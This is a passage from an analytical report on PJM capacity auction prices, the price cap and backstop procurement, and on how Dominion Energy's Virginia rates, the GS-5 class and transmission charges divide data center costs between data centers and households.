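The amount PJM bought still rose by more than 3,700 MW, mainly because PJM changed how much credit it gives existing plants and fewer plants stayed out of the auction. The change in credit also raised the requirement, which grew by 3,613 MW. Almost two thirds of that increase came from the new conversion factor, and only about 1,270 MW came from a higher load forecast. Data centers are behind most of the growth in the forecast, but comparing the two requirements without adjusting for the new factor would exaggerate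 how much load PJM added in a year.

The offers PJM rejected could not have filled the shortage. They totaled about 950 MW, including 77 MW of year-round capacity and about 870 MW of winter-only capacity that PJM could not pair with summer capacity to make a full-year commitment.

Timing is one reason for the lack of new plants. PJM normally holds these auctions more than three years ahead, but earlier delays have shortened the schedule, and July's auction took place about 23 months before the delivery year. A large gas plant planned in response to July's price would have little chance of being finished by June 2028. In its *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report*, PJM attributes the earlier shortfall to a surge in data center load and problems in global supply chains.

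### What one megawatt costs

At the cap, a megawatt of capacity for a year costs:

$325 × 365 days = $118,625

A megawatt of capacity for a year cost about $10,600 in 2024/2025, when the price was $28.92 per MW-day. At $118,625 per megawatt, the 138,318 MW that PJM bought cost $16.4 billion, the total in most headlines.

A data center that draws 1,000 MW at peak times would need about 940 MW of unforced capacity, which would cost roughly $112 million a year. Capacity would add about $13 to the cost of each megawatt-hour if the data center ran at that level all year. That is small compared with the cost of leaving its AI chips idle, so high capacity prices are unlikely to make many developers wait.

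Customers will pay less than $16.4 billion extra because many of their suppliers also sell capacity. For example, a utility that needs 1,000 MW and owns 900 MW of plants pays $118.6 million for capacity and receives $106.8 million for its plants, a net cost of $11.9 million. Dominion's plants protect its Virginia customers in this way, and long-term fixed-price contracts give buyers similar protection.

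The $16.4 billion also excludes the utilities that supply their own capacity. It would have been about $0.8 billion higher if PJM had bought the missing 6,831 MW at the same price, so part of the reason the total did not rise from the year before is that PJM again failed to buy enough.

### How much of the cost comes from data centers

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, attributes $6.3 billion of the July total, or 38%, to data centers. Its president, Joseph Bowring, gave the figure to Utility Dive soon after the auction. To produce such estimates, the monitor removes existing data centers and those PJM expects from the load forecast, recalculates the auction, and attributes the difference in cost to data centers.

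The small example above shows why the estimate can be so large. If the missing 15 MW of demand were data centers, this method would assign them 57.5% of the cost for 15% of the load. Removing any other 15 MW, such as a group of factories, would give the same 57.5%. If analysts repeated this for every group of customers, the shares would add up to far more than 100%. The monitor's estimate therefore measures how the total would change without data centers, not their share of the bill.

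Data centers account for most of the recent growth, which is a good reason to single them out. The case is weaker for the older ones, because Northern Virginia has had large data centers for many years and PJM's prices were low for much of that time. According to the American Public Power Association's summary of a 2025 analysis by the monitor, requiring new data centers to bring their own power plants would leave other customers with little exposure to uncertain forecasts, but the effect of the data centers already on the system would remain.

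The rerun also has to keep plant owners' offers the same. Without data centers, prices would have been lower for years, and some owners would probably have closed plants that are now in the auction. There would then have been less supply than in the rerun, and the saving would have been smaller. The estimate is therefore probably too high as a long-run figure, though it is reasonable for a single auction.

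The $6.3 billion is also more than data centers cost other customers, because data centers pay for capacity too. At the price cap, they pay about $1.2 billion for every 10,000 MW of capacity they need. BNEF's 16 GW of data centers in PJM would draw close to 10,000 MW if they ran at the 60% average implied by its national figures. By this rough estimate, other customers' share of the increase is closer to $5 billion.

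Bowring puts the total for the last four auctions at $29.4 billion out of $63.6 billion, or 46%. An earlier count in Bloomberg's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid’s Power Cost* (2026) gave $23.1 billion, or 49%, for the first three. The estimates for the individual auctions move in a surprising direction:

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day in most of PJM | Total | Monitor's estimate for data centers | Share | Remainder |
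|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/2026 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% | $5.4 billion |
| 2026/2027 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% | $8.8 billion |
| 2027/2028 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% | $9.9 billion |
| 2028/2029 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% | $10.1 billion |

Data centers' estimated share of auction costs fell from 63% to 38% even as their number grew, in large part because of the price cap that began with the 2026/2027 auction. Additional data centers can't push the price above the cap, which limits the measured difference between costs with and without them. The estimated cost without data centers has nearly doubled, a sign that supply has also tightened for other reasons.

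The same estimates may also appear as much larger percentages. For 2026/2027, the monitor reported that data centers raised the auction's cost by 82%. That figure compares the $7.3 billion they added with the $8.8 billion the auction would have cost without them. The 45% in the table compares the $7.3 billion with the actual total.

The monitor's estimate that data centers accounted for 9% of wholesale power costs in early 2026 has a different denominator from the 46% figure. Wholesale costs include electricity and transmission as well as capacity. Early 2026 also falls in the first delivery year in the table, when data centers' share of capacity costs was 63%. If the 9% refers only to capacity charges, it is consistent with that 63% share as long as capacity made up about 14% of wholesale costs (63% of 14% is 9%), which is plausible. The later auctions cannot have affected costs in early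 2026, because customers had not yet begun to pay those prices.

The 9% figure also casts doubt on the claim, which Tom's Hardware attributed to the monitor, that data centers caused a 75.5% rise in regional power costs. A rise of that size would make up 43% of the new total, and data centers' 9% would explain about a fifth of it. Bowring says data centers have also raised energy and transmission costs, so their full effect is probably larger, but it would have to be several times larger to account for the whole increase.

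SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI chips and data centers, puts more of the blame on PJM. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs. They estimate that errors in PJM's model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. The firm sells access to its version of the model, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its argument is compatible with the monitor's. In a tight market, removing either the data centers or the modeling errors could lower the price sharply, so the same billions of dollars could be attributed to either one.

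### The dispute over the price cap

The cap came from an agreement between PJM and Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania's governor, after the price jumped to $269.92. It first covered two auctions. In February 2026, PJM's board moved to extend it to two more (PJM, 2026). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power markets, approved this, so the cap will also apply in the auction for 2029/2030.

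PJM recalculated the July auction without the price cap and floor and got a price of $554.72 per MW-day in most of the region. At that price, the auction would have cost customers $29.7 billion, $13.3 billion more than the actual result. Utility Dive reports that the monitor estimated a saving of $13.1 billion for the two earlier auctions.

In PJM's simulation without the price cap, capacity costs $13.3 billion more but increases by only 77 MW, because PJM had already accepted nearly every year-round offer. The cap seems to have had very little effect on supply in the July auction itself.

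Critics of the cap worry more about the plants that nobody offered. PJM warns in its auction report that a cap can reduce investment, and notes that sellers might have made different offers without one. Developers consider likely revenue over decades when deciding whether to build a gas plant. The cap makes that investment less attractive by removing the highest prices when capacity is scarce, particularly if developers expect governors to extend it again.

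With the cap, prices also don't show where PJM needs new plants most. In the simulation, the price around Chicago is $776.69, well above the rest of the region, because the local grid can't import enough power. Under the cap, a plant there earns the same $325 as a plant anywhere else. PJM's representative acknowledged this effect, according to Power Magazine. The problem also concerns Virginia. In PJM's simulation of the previous auction, Dominion's area had the higher price, and PJM's planning figures for 2029/2030 show that neither Dominion's area nor Chicago's could import all the capacity it might need in some emergencies.

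Julia Hoos of the consulting firm Aurora Energy warned of "an intervention doom loop" in an interview with Utility Dive (Howland 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*). In this loop, a shortage leads officials to change the rules, investors wait to see the new rules, and the delay makes the shortage worse. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) also finds that investors are reluctant to build, because nobody knows how much data center load will appear and because PJM keeps considering major reforms.

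It is unclear how much the cap has discouraged construction. Even $325 is more than 11 times the price in 2024/2025, yet the amount of new capacity fell. That suggests equipment shortages, slow grid connections and uncertainty about the rules matter at least as much as the price. But three auctions on a compressed schedule are a poor test, because few investors could have responded in time at any price.

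### The backstop procurement

PJM has tried to get around the problem by paying more only for new capacity. It plans to hold a one-time purchase, called the Reliability Backstop Procurement, in addition to the regular auctions. PJM (2026) announced the idea in January, after the first shortfall, and governors and the White House backed a similar set of principles that month.

Sellers of new capacity would get contracts of up to 15 years, whereas the regular auction guarantees a price for only one. PJM would pay up to an average of $555 per MW-day, almost exactly the price in its simulation without the cap. At that price, filling the whole 6,831 MW gap would cost:

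6,831 MW × $555 × 365 days = about $1.4 billion a year

Removing the cap would have cost $13.3 billion for the year, because every existing plant would have received the higher price too. The backstop is a much cheaper way to pay for new plants, at least at first. Its cost could reach about $21 billion over 15 years, and customers would owe it even if the data centers never arrived. The backstop could also weaken the regular auction, since a developer who expects another backstop has little reason to accept $325.

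In its July decision, PJM (2026) set the target at the shortfall from the latest auction, minus any new capacity that large customers had already arranged for themselves. PJM has encouraged such deals by matching data center companies with power plant developers. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* that PJM filed the plan with FERC around the end of July, with a forecast that data center demand could grow by 70 GW by 2038. PJM also conceded that the plan would work only if states shielded their ordinary retail customers from the costs.

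Deciding who would pay was difficult because PJM can charge utilities and other electricity suppliers, but states decide how those companies divide the cost among their customers. On September 29, FERC accepted most of the plan but suspended it for five months, mainly because of concerns about who would pay. PJM, which had intended to start taking offers the next day, postponed the procurement. FERC's chair called the situation a "mess" (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, 2026). The Department of Energy then urged PJM to make large new customers pay for the plants and lines they need (*Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers*, 2026).

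PJM filed a revised proposal on October 29. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) describes a new way to divide the cost, in which PJM would compare each area's actual summer peak in 2026 with the forecast for 2028/2029 and charge suppliers according to the growth in large loads. Virginia could pay a large share because of its many projects, while an area with no new data centers would pay little or nothing. PJM also dropped an exemption for some city-owned utilities and cooperatives.

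The procurement has not taken place. Under the revised schedule, PJM would accept bids from March 1 to March 28, 2027, and publish the results on May 10. That leaves less than 13 months before June 2028, too little time to build most kinds of power plant from scratch. Much of the new capacity would therefore have to come from projects already well advanced, or it would arrive after the year PJM first needs it.

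The procurement may be much smaller by then. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that the target could shrink from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW after utilities lowered their forecasts of large loads (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). At $555 per MW-day, 630 MW would cost about $128 million a year. If that estimate is right, about nine tenths of the July shortfall came from data centers and other large loads that the utilities no longer expect in time.

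### Curtailment and the December auction

PJM's other proposal, which it called "connect and manage," would let data centers connect even without enough power plants to serve them at all times. Large new customers that brought their own new generation would get the same service as everyone else. Those that didn't would have to use less grid power when supplies ran short, before PJM turned to its emergency demand response programs.

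For a data center, this might mean running backup generators or shifting work elsewhere for a few hours in exchange for an earlier connection. Other customers would benefit because PJM would no longer need to buy capacity for the new loads. PJM's board told its staff to exclude from future auctions any large loads beyond those in the 2028/2029 forecast, according to a letter to state legislators from PJM (2026).

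FERC rejected most of the plan in October, finding that it intruded on state authority and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The plan would treat two identical, neighboring data centers differently, because PJM would cut off the newer one first based on when it joined the forecast. Texas avoids the dispute over state authority because it has written curtailment of large loads into state law.

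The decision had an immediate effect on the next auction, which covers June 2029 to May 2030. PJM had published these figures for it at the end of August:

| | July 2026 auction | December 2026 auction |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery year | 2028/2029 | 2029/2030 |
| Forecast peak load | 165,954 MW | 171,916 MW |
| Reliability requirement | 156,013 MW | 158,712 MW |
| Price cap per MW-day | $325.00 | $337.83 |
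| Price floor per MW-day | $175.00 | $181.91 |

The cap rose without a policy change because PJM now gives less credit to the type of plant it uses as a reference. The same payment per megawatt of actual plant therefore equals a higher payment per credited megawatt.

Maryland's official consumer advocate, the Office of People's Counsel, had already questioned the forecast in *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026), a letter dated August 28. The office pointed out that PJM would hold the auction in December, about two months before finishing a new forecast with stricter checks on data center projects. As an example, it cited Exelon, which owns several utilities in PJM and had cut its list of "high probability" projects from 18 GW to 11 GW in about half a year.

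PJM (2026) replied that its curtailment plan would solve the problem. It reasoned that developers were unlikely to promise power plants for data centers they would not build, so PJM would remove those data centers from the auction along with other new loads that had no capacity. This answer was sensible in September, but the plan no longer offered customers much protection after FERC rejected most of it.

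In November, the market monitor and consumer advocates from several states asked PJM to delay the auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast. They argued that going ahead would threaten reliability and could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). As of November 19, PJM still planned to hold the auction in December.

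A smaller forecast would save customers money only if the cut were large enough to end the shortage, or nearly end it. In July PJM bought nearly everything on offer at the cap, so removing 2,000 MW of doubtful load would have reduced the reported shortage but left the price at $325. The cuts behind the Jefferies estimate might be large enough. If PJM bought as much capacity as in July, each $10 off the price would save about $500 million, and a fall from the cap to the floor would save nearly $8 billion.

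Delay would also shorten the notice that plant owners get. A December auction gives them about two and a half years, slightly more than in July, and PJM is trying to get back to three. Bowring would prefer a more lasting solution, in which data centers contract for their own power plants and PJM holds a separate auction, with 15-year contracts, for those that can't. Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from the cost of their data centers. Bowring says that PJM's current rules make the pledge impossible to keep, because in a single auction every customer pays the price that data centers help to set.

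## Dominion Energy's data center customers and household bills in Virginia

Capacity payments are only part of what data centers cost Virginia's electricity customers. Dominion Energy also has to build power plants, substations and lines to serve the data centers. The State Corporation Commission, which sets Dominion's rates, decides how much of that cost households pay. Bob Blue, Dominion's chief executive, told investors in October 2025 that data centers bought more than 25% of the electricity the company sold in Virginia, according to S&P Global.

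### From a request to a contract

Dominion had 54.9 GW of data center capacity in some stage of contracting at the end of October 2026, according to *Dominion sees $137M net income boost from rate increase* (DiGangi, 2026). The total was about 47 GW a year earlier and 40 GW in December 2024. It is now more than twice last winter's peak load of 25.4 GW in Dominion's part of PJM.

The total combines projects at three very different levels of commitment:

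| Document the customer signs | What follows |
|---|---|
| Substation engineering letter of authorization | Dominion designs the substation |
| Construction letter of authorization | Dominion reserves capacity for the project and orders equipment once the customer has paid deposits |
| Electric service agreement | The customer commits to a contracted capacity, a tariff and collateral, and Dominion can install a meter |

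Just over 12 GW, or 22% of the total, has reached the last stage. But Dominion has told PJM that it treats projects with a construction letter as firm load and uses them to support its load forecast, so a project can enter the forecast before the customer has agreed to buy any electricity. The equipment deposits are a real commitment, although Dominion refunds them when the site gets power, typically about three years later.

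In a February 2026 filing, Dominion reported that data centers had requested 70,000 MW, nearly three times the record peak of 24,678 MW from January 2025 (JoJack, 2026, *Dominion prepares for 70,000 MW in data center demand*). Dominion made the filing after the commission ordered it to submit its connection rules for public review.

PJM evidently doesn't expect most of this load within ten years, since it forecasts that the area's summer peak will grow by only about 16 GW in that time. BNEF's national figures suggest that data centers draw 60% of their capacity. At that rate, about 27 GW of data centers would account for all of the growth. That is half of what Dominion has in its contracting process and well under half of what developers have requested.

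When the commission set Dominion's rates for 2026 and 2027, it counted the company's planned data center spending only for projects that had a signed service agreement or a construction letter that was signed or pending.

### Power plants in the 2026 resource plan

Dominion filed its latest long-range plan on October 15, 2026. The plan includes nearly 9 GW of new gas-fired plants, more than the company's entire gas fleet in Virginia today, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Dominion Talks Batteries, Plans 9 GW of Gas; Merger Nears Showdown* (2026). At 60% utilization, the 12 GW of data centers with service agreements would draw about 7 GW on average, so the new plants are roughly the size needed for those customers, with little left for the other 43 GW.

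The plan is only a projection, and Dominion needs separate approval for each plant. One project already in progress is the Chesterfield Energy Reliability Center, a plant of about 944 MW south of Richmond, which the Virginia State Corporation Commission addressed in a separate *Final Order* (2025). A proposed 3 GW gas plant to power data centers would test the limits of the state's climate law, according to Canary Media's *Virginia kept its climate law. Dominion sees a loophole*.

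That law, the Virginia Clean Economy Act, requires Dominion to generate its electricity without carbon emissions by 2045. If a gas plant opened in 2032 and had to close by that deadline, customers would pay for it over 13 years instead of several decades, and the annual charge would be much higher. The commission therefore requires Dominion to model the retirement of all its gas plants by 2045, as WHRO (2025) reported about the previous plan.

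In December 2026, Dominion also proposed 2,800 MW of solar and storage projects in eight Virginia localities, its largest such proposal so far (Heckt 2026, *Dominion proposes largest-ever increase of solar and storage projects*). Dominion's load is now highest in winter, so a megawatt of solar does not replace a megawatt of gas at the peak.

Long-range demand forecasts deserve some suspicion. Press accounts of Dominion's 2025 plan, including Virginia Business (2025), reported that demand would grow by about 5% a year and double by 2045. Growth of 5% a year for 20 years would multiply demand by 2.65, while doubling takes only about 3.5% a year, so either growth slows over the period or the two numbers measure different things. Supplying the difference would take many power plants. Under the Code of Virginia's *Integrated resource plan required* (2026), Dominion must file its next updated plan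 by October 2027 and another every three years after that.

### The GS-5 rate class

In its *Final Order* (2025) of November 25, the Virginia State Corporation Commission created a rate class, GS-5, to reduce the risk that other customers pay for plants and lines that data centers turn out not to need. The class takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The class covers customers with a demand of at least 25 MW on one continuous site and a load factor of at least 75%. Load factor is a customer's average draw divided by its highest draw, so a customer that peaks at 40 MW would have to average at least 30 MW. Most large data centers should qualify, and a factory that runs day and night should also qualify.

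A GS-5 customer signs a contract for 14 years and pays for a minimum amount of demand whether or not it uses it. The minimum is 85% of contracted demand for distribution (local lines), 85% for transmission (high-voltage lines) and 60% for generation. For a customer with a 100 MW contract, the charges work like this:

| Actual demand | Demand billed for distribution and transmission | Demand billed for generation |
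|---|---|---|
| 30 MW | 85 MW | 60 MW |
| 50 MW | 85 MW | 60 MW |
| 70 MW | 85 MW | 70 MW |
| 90 MW | 90 MW | 90 MW |

The customer that draws 30 MW pays for nearly three times the wires and twice the generation it uses. This could be common, since the highest peaks in the Texas meter readings that Rosenberg and colleagues studied averaged only 40% to 50% of the approved connection after two years. Virginia data centers with the same pattern would pay both minimums, so developers have a good reason to ask for less capacity.

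The minimums still don't cover all of Dominion's potential costs. If Dominion builds 100 MW of generation for this customer, other customers may have to pay for the 40 MW that this customer doesn't pay for, unless Dominion can sell the output. The commission also left PJM capacity costs out of the generation minimum. If a data center opens late, Dominion could still owe PJM for the data center's capacity and would not recover that money through the minimum charge.

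The 14 years can include up to four years in which the customer's contracted demand rises in steps. A developer that uses all four would owe the full minimum for only about ten years. If it closes or defaults, it owes an exit fee equal to the minimum charges for the rest of the contract, less the charges for any capacity that another customer takes over.

A bankrupt company may be unable to pay its exit fee, so the commission also requires collateral of $1.5 million per megawatt, or $150 million for 100 MW. A company with strong credit can reduce that amount by up to 70%, to $45 million, and Dominion releases one fourteenth of the requirement each year. The collateral matters most for companies that have never built a data center, and BNEF found that such companies own 52 of the 100 largest US projects.

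Customers can also give up as much as 20% of their contracted capacity at no cost, and another 30% if someone else agrees to take it, with three years' notice for each reduction. A 100 MW customer could reduce its contract to 50 MW this way, which would cut its minimums to 42.5 MW for wires and 30 MW for generation.

#### Who the terms apply to

GS-5's 14-year contract and collateral requirements apply only to companies that begin service and sign an electric service agreement on or after January 1, 2027. Most of the 12 GW already under service agreements therefore seems to be exempt, and any developer ready to sign in late 2026 had a reason to do so before the new year.

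The commission exempted customers that Dominion was already serving before 2016 from the minimum charges, which implies that existing customers that joined in 2016 or later will have to pay them. It also gave existing customers one chance to lower their contracted demand without penalty before the rules take effect. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, had requested that change.

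Large customers wanted minimums that followed their use more closely, and some proposed basing them on a rolling 12-month average. If the average covered measured demand, a customer that drew 30 MW for a year would have a minimum of 25.5 MW for wires, less than it was already using. Dominion would then have had almost no protection if a data center sat empty. The commission rejected that proposal but accepted an exemption for planned maintenance and let customers transfer a whole contract to another company.

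Another dispute concerned customers that buy electricity from a competing supplier, as Virginia allows some large users to do. They could pay for generation twice, once to the supplier and once through Dominion's minimum charge. The commission still applied the minimum to them, with exemptions for some existing arrangements, because Dominion has to plan years ahead for customers that could buy from either company. This is somewhat hard on a data center that never intends to buy Dominion's power, but Dominion can't know that when it decides whether to build.

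### Do data centers pay their share?

The main official study is *Data Centers in Virginia*, published in December 2024 by the state's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC). JLARC found that data centers were paying the full cost of their service under the rates at the time, but it expected their growth to raise other customers' bills.

Newer figures are less favorable to data centers. In the 2025 rate case, Dominion recalculated its costs with the future GS-5 customers in a group of their own. The study estimates the return that Dominion earned on the equipment serving each group during 2024:

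| Group | Return on all services | Return on transmission |
|---|---|---|
| Future GS-5 customers | 6.28% | 3.01% |
| Other GS-4 customers | 20.75% | 22.41% |

GS-4 is the existing class for large businesses. The GS-5 returns were the lowest of any class except outdoor lighting.

A customer group with a low return pays little beyond its operating costs toward the capital that Dominion has invested to serve it. The commission allows Dominion a 9.8% return on shareholders' money, which makes up about 52% of its capital. To earn that, Dominion needs a 5.1% return on its total capital (9.8% × 52%), before covering any interest on debt. By this measure, 6.28% may be a little too low for GS-5 customers, and 3.01% is clearly too low.

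The split may explain part of the difference from JLARC's finding. When data centers shared a class with other large businesses, high returns from some customers could hide low returns from others. The method also matters, because the study divided transmission costs differently than the commission does when setting transmission rates. The 3.01% figure therefore does not directly measure what those rates were meant to collect.

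A utility can defensibly divide the cost of a shared line or power plant in several ways. Suppose data centers draw a steady 100 MW. Households draw 200 MW in the coldest hour of the year, when total demand is highest, and an average of 150 MW across the 12 monthly peak hours. If the utility divides costs by demand in the year's highest hour, data centers pay 100/300, or 33%. If it uses the average of the 12 monthly peaks, they pay 100/250, or 40%. The first method assumes the line was built to meet the annual peak, while the second assumes customers need it all year.

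Dominion divides generation and other plant costs among customer groups using a method called Average and Excess. It assigns part of the cost according to each group's average use and the rest according to how far the group's peak rises above that average. Data centers run steadily, so their peak rises very little above their average, and households pay most of the second part. The commission has told Dominion to propose three alternatives in its 2027 rate review, including at least one that would use peaks from six or more months.

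Clean Virginia's *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025) criticized the delay. The group campaigns for lower bills and cleaner power. Its complaint has some merit, because Dominion is proposing billions of dollars' worth of plants before the commission has decided how to divide their cost.

Some data centers avoid Dominion's standard generation rates by paying wholesale market prices. While Dominion is short of power, this protects other customers because the data centers pay for the extra electricity Dominion has to buy. If too many customers choose the market option and market prices fall below standard rates, costs can shift to everyone else. The commission told Dominion to keep participation below its power shortfall.

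### Lines that serve one data center

In the summer of 2026, Dominion asked to collect about $1.5 billion through its yearly transmission charge. Andrew Major, an attorney for Virginia's State Corporation Commission, said that every proposed method of dividing the cost among customers still left "a glaring cross-class subsidization" in favor of new large customers (DiGangi, 2026, *Virginia SCC weighs Dominion data center transmission cost allocation*).

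The commission's July 31 order made two changes. First, it adjusted the formula based on 12 monthly peaks, which cut the increase in a typical household's monthly bill from $2.90 to $0.94, according to Utility Dive's *Dominion ordered to directly assign some transmission costs to data centers* (2026). The adjustment lowered the household share by 2.84% and raised the GS-4 share by 4.33%. These figures are probably percentage points of the total cost, because a 2.84% cut in the household transmission charge would save $1.96 only if that charge were about $69 a month, which is far too much for a bill of around $160.

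Second, the commission told Dominion to write a policy requiring large customers to pay up front for "direct connect" facilities, the substations and lines that link one site to the main grid. The payment will cover whatever the customer's regular transmission charges do not. For example, if a substation cost $50 million and the utility expected $30 million from those charges, the customer would owe $20 million up front. Until now, Dominion has spread such costs across all its customers.

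According to TechInformed's *Virginia sets path to charge data centers for grid links*, the policy will apply only to new or expanding large customers, and only for facilities that Dominion would not have built without them. Aton (2026) reported in *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers* that the policy should shift hundreds of millions of dollars away from the public, but the exact amount depends on the details. Dominion had 90 days to file a draft.

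Google and Amazon had asked for the payments to be voluntary. Amazon proposed that developers could pay for their own facilities in exchange for faster connections. Dominion and the technology companies also argued that the commission should wait to see how GS-5 worked before it changed anything else. DiGangi (2026), in *Microsoft ‘preserving its ability’ to challenge data center transmission costs decision*, reported in September that Microsoft had kept open the option to appeal by a November deadline.

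This was an early test of the technology companies' White House pledge to protect consumers from data center costs. A company can support that pledge and still oppose a mandatory charge, because it can pay voluntarily. But a voluntary system leaves other customers exposed to the costs of any company that chooses not to pay, including the many developers that never signed the pledge. The pledge is also easier to apply to a substation that serves one customer than to a regional line that serves thousands.

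### Lines that serve a whole region

The July order left the largest transmission projects for later. Royal Examiner describes one of them, Valley Link, a planned 765-kilovolt line that would run 115 miles from Lynchburg to Culpeper and bring more power to Northern Virginia. The commission said it might one day assign the line's cost to the GS-5 class, though it could assign only Virginia's share.

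PJM divides the cost of such lines among the utility areas in its territory. For the biggest lines, including all those of 500 kilovolts and above, it splits half the cost among all the areas in proportion to peak load and charges the other half to the areas that use the line most, according to a computer model of power flows. For smaller lines in its regional plan, PJM generally relies on the flow model alone. When a utility plans a line for its own local needs, its area pays the full cost.

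Suppose a new line costs $1 billion. Dominion's area has roughly 15% of PJM's peak load, and the flow model might attribute 80% of the line's use to it. The division would be:

| Part of the cost | Dominion's area | All other areas |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million divided by peak load | $75 million | $425 million |
| $500 million divided by modeled use | $400 million | $100 million |
| Total | $475 million | $525 million |

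Customers elsewhere would pay more than half the cost of a line that mostly served Virginia. (The 80% is only an illustration, and PJM recalculates the shares as loads and flows change.)

Maryland's Office of People's Counsel objected to how PJM divided the cost of new transmission lines in 2024, after PJM approved a package of about $5 billion. It argued that Maryland households should not have to pay for lines that PJM needed because of data centers in Virginia. FERC accepted PJM's division of the cost, which followed the existing formula.

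One argument for the formula is that a very large line makes the whole network more reliable and lets cheap power travel further, and those benefits are hard to trace to individual customers. Another is that the need for a line can have several causes, such as the closure of an old power plant. But the formula was designed for a system in which load grew slowly in most places. It doesn't account for why an area's load is growing, so the charge is the same for a new data center as for a new suburb with the same load.

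State regulators can't fix this on their own. Virginia's commission can move Virginia's share of the cost from households to data centers, but it can't reduce Maryland's share. Maryland's regulators can divide that share only among Maryland customers, so they can't charge the data centers in Loudoun County. PJM's revised backstop plan, which would charge each area according to its growth in large loads, is closer to what Maryland's advocate wants, but it covers power plants, not power lines.

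### What households pay

The typical bill in Dominion's rate cases is for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month. It was $149.92 on July 1, 2025. The commission has since approved these increases:

| Change | Monthly increase |
|---|---|
| Base rates from January 2026 | $11.24 |
| Base rates from January 2027 | $2.36 |
| Transmission charge, order of July 2026 | $0.94 |
| Total | $14.54 |

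Together, the two base-rate increases would bring the bill to about $164, before changes in fuel and other charges. Dominion had asked for a base-rate increase of $19.57 over the two years, so the approved $13.60 is about 30% less, as Cardinal News reported.

Many people told the commission that the increase was meant to subsidize data centers. The commission instead pointed to higher costs for materials and labor, and noted that Dominion had earned less than its authorized return in 2023 and 2024. It did not break the increase down by cause, but the split between distribution and generation in its accounts gives some idea. Of the $775.6 million that the new base rates add to annual revenue by 2027, $454.0 million (59%) is for distribution and $321.7 million is for generation.

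Distribution means local poles, wires, transformers and meters, and the crews that maintain them. Dominion builds some of this equipment for data centers, but distribution spending also covers replacing old equipment and repairing storm damage, a cost the commission spreads by using a three-year average. If data centers had caused the entire increase in generation costs and none of the increase in distribution costs, they would account for about $5.60 of the $13.60. This figure is rough, but the evidence doesn't support blaming data centers for most of the increase so far.

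Some of the effect on household bills will come later. The Virginia State Corporation Commission postponed a decision on how Dominion will recover certain capacity costs that it has recorded but not yet collected from customers. The high prices in PJM's recent auctions also apply to years that have only partly begun. Transmission is becoming a major cost too. Dominion invested $1,246 million in transmission in 2024, almost as much as the $1,327 million it invested in distribution, according to a commission report.

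Fuel is a separate charge that rises and falls mainly with the price of natural gas. In October 2026 the commission let Dominion recover unpaid fuel costs by issuing bonds, for the second time since 2023 (Paullin, 2026, *Virginia regulators approve Dominion's fuel cost recovery, securitization*). Customers repay the bonds over several years, which keeps the bill from jumping but adds interest. Data centers affect the fuel charge by adding to demand, although they didn't set the price of gas in Virginia. When demand is high, Dominion has to run more expensive plants or buy from the market, and the fuel charge spreads the higher average cost across all customers.

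Clean Virginia's *The Path to Affordable Power* (2026) lists several other causes of high bills, including coal plants that may run when cheaper power is available and efficiency programs that miss their targets. The commission was also concerned about the efficiency programs and counted only two thirds of the savings that Dominion had forecast from them.

#### Forecasts of future bills

JLARC's cost study estimated that a typical Dominion household could pay $14 to $37 more a month for generation and transmission by 2040, after adjusting for inflation. New plants and lines would account for part of the increase. Market prices would also rise if suppliers could not build fast enough to keep up with data centers.

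*Data center demand surges* (Locke, 2026) reports that Dominion's 2026 plan projects bills could rise by more than $100 over 20 years. This is hard to compare with JLARC's much smaller figure because Dominion's projection covers the whole bill and every cause of higher costs. It also matters whether the $100 includes inflation. If the projection is in future dollars, an increase from $160 to $260 over 20 years is about 2.5% a year, which is close to normal inflation. If it is in today's dollars, the same increase is more than 60% in real terms.

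JLARC's estimate is the better guide to data centers' effect because JLARC set out to measure it, but the estimate is two years old. Since then, the data centers in Dominion's contracting process have grown from 40 GW to 55 GW, and PJM has held the last three of its four expensive auctions. The commission has also created GS-5 and ordered data centers to pay for their own connections, which should reduce the household share.

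### When large customers lower other people's rates

A new data center can lower rates for a utility's other customers if serving it requires little new equipment. Much of a utility's cost is fixed. A power line, for example, costs the same however much electricity it carries, so other customers can pay less when the data center covers part of that cost.

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $6 billion a year and sells 100 TWh, so that it needs 6 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. New data centers then buy another 20 TWh, and all customers pay the same rate. What happens to the rate depends on how much the utility has to build:

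| New fixed costs per year | Total fixed costs | Sales | Fixed cost per kWh | Change for a household using 1,000 kWh a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.8 billion | $6.8 billion | 120 TWh | 5.67 cents | −$3.33 |
| $1.2 billion | $7.2 billion | 120 TWh | 6.00 cents | None |
| $1.6 billion | $7.6 billion | 120 TWh | 6.33 cents | +$3.33 |

The break-even point is where new equipment costs the same per kilowatt-hour as the old. A utility with spare plants and lines will be below it, but one that has to build at today's prices, and whose customers have largely paid off its existing equipment, will probably be above it.

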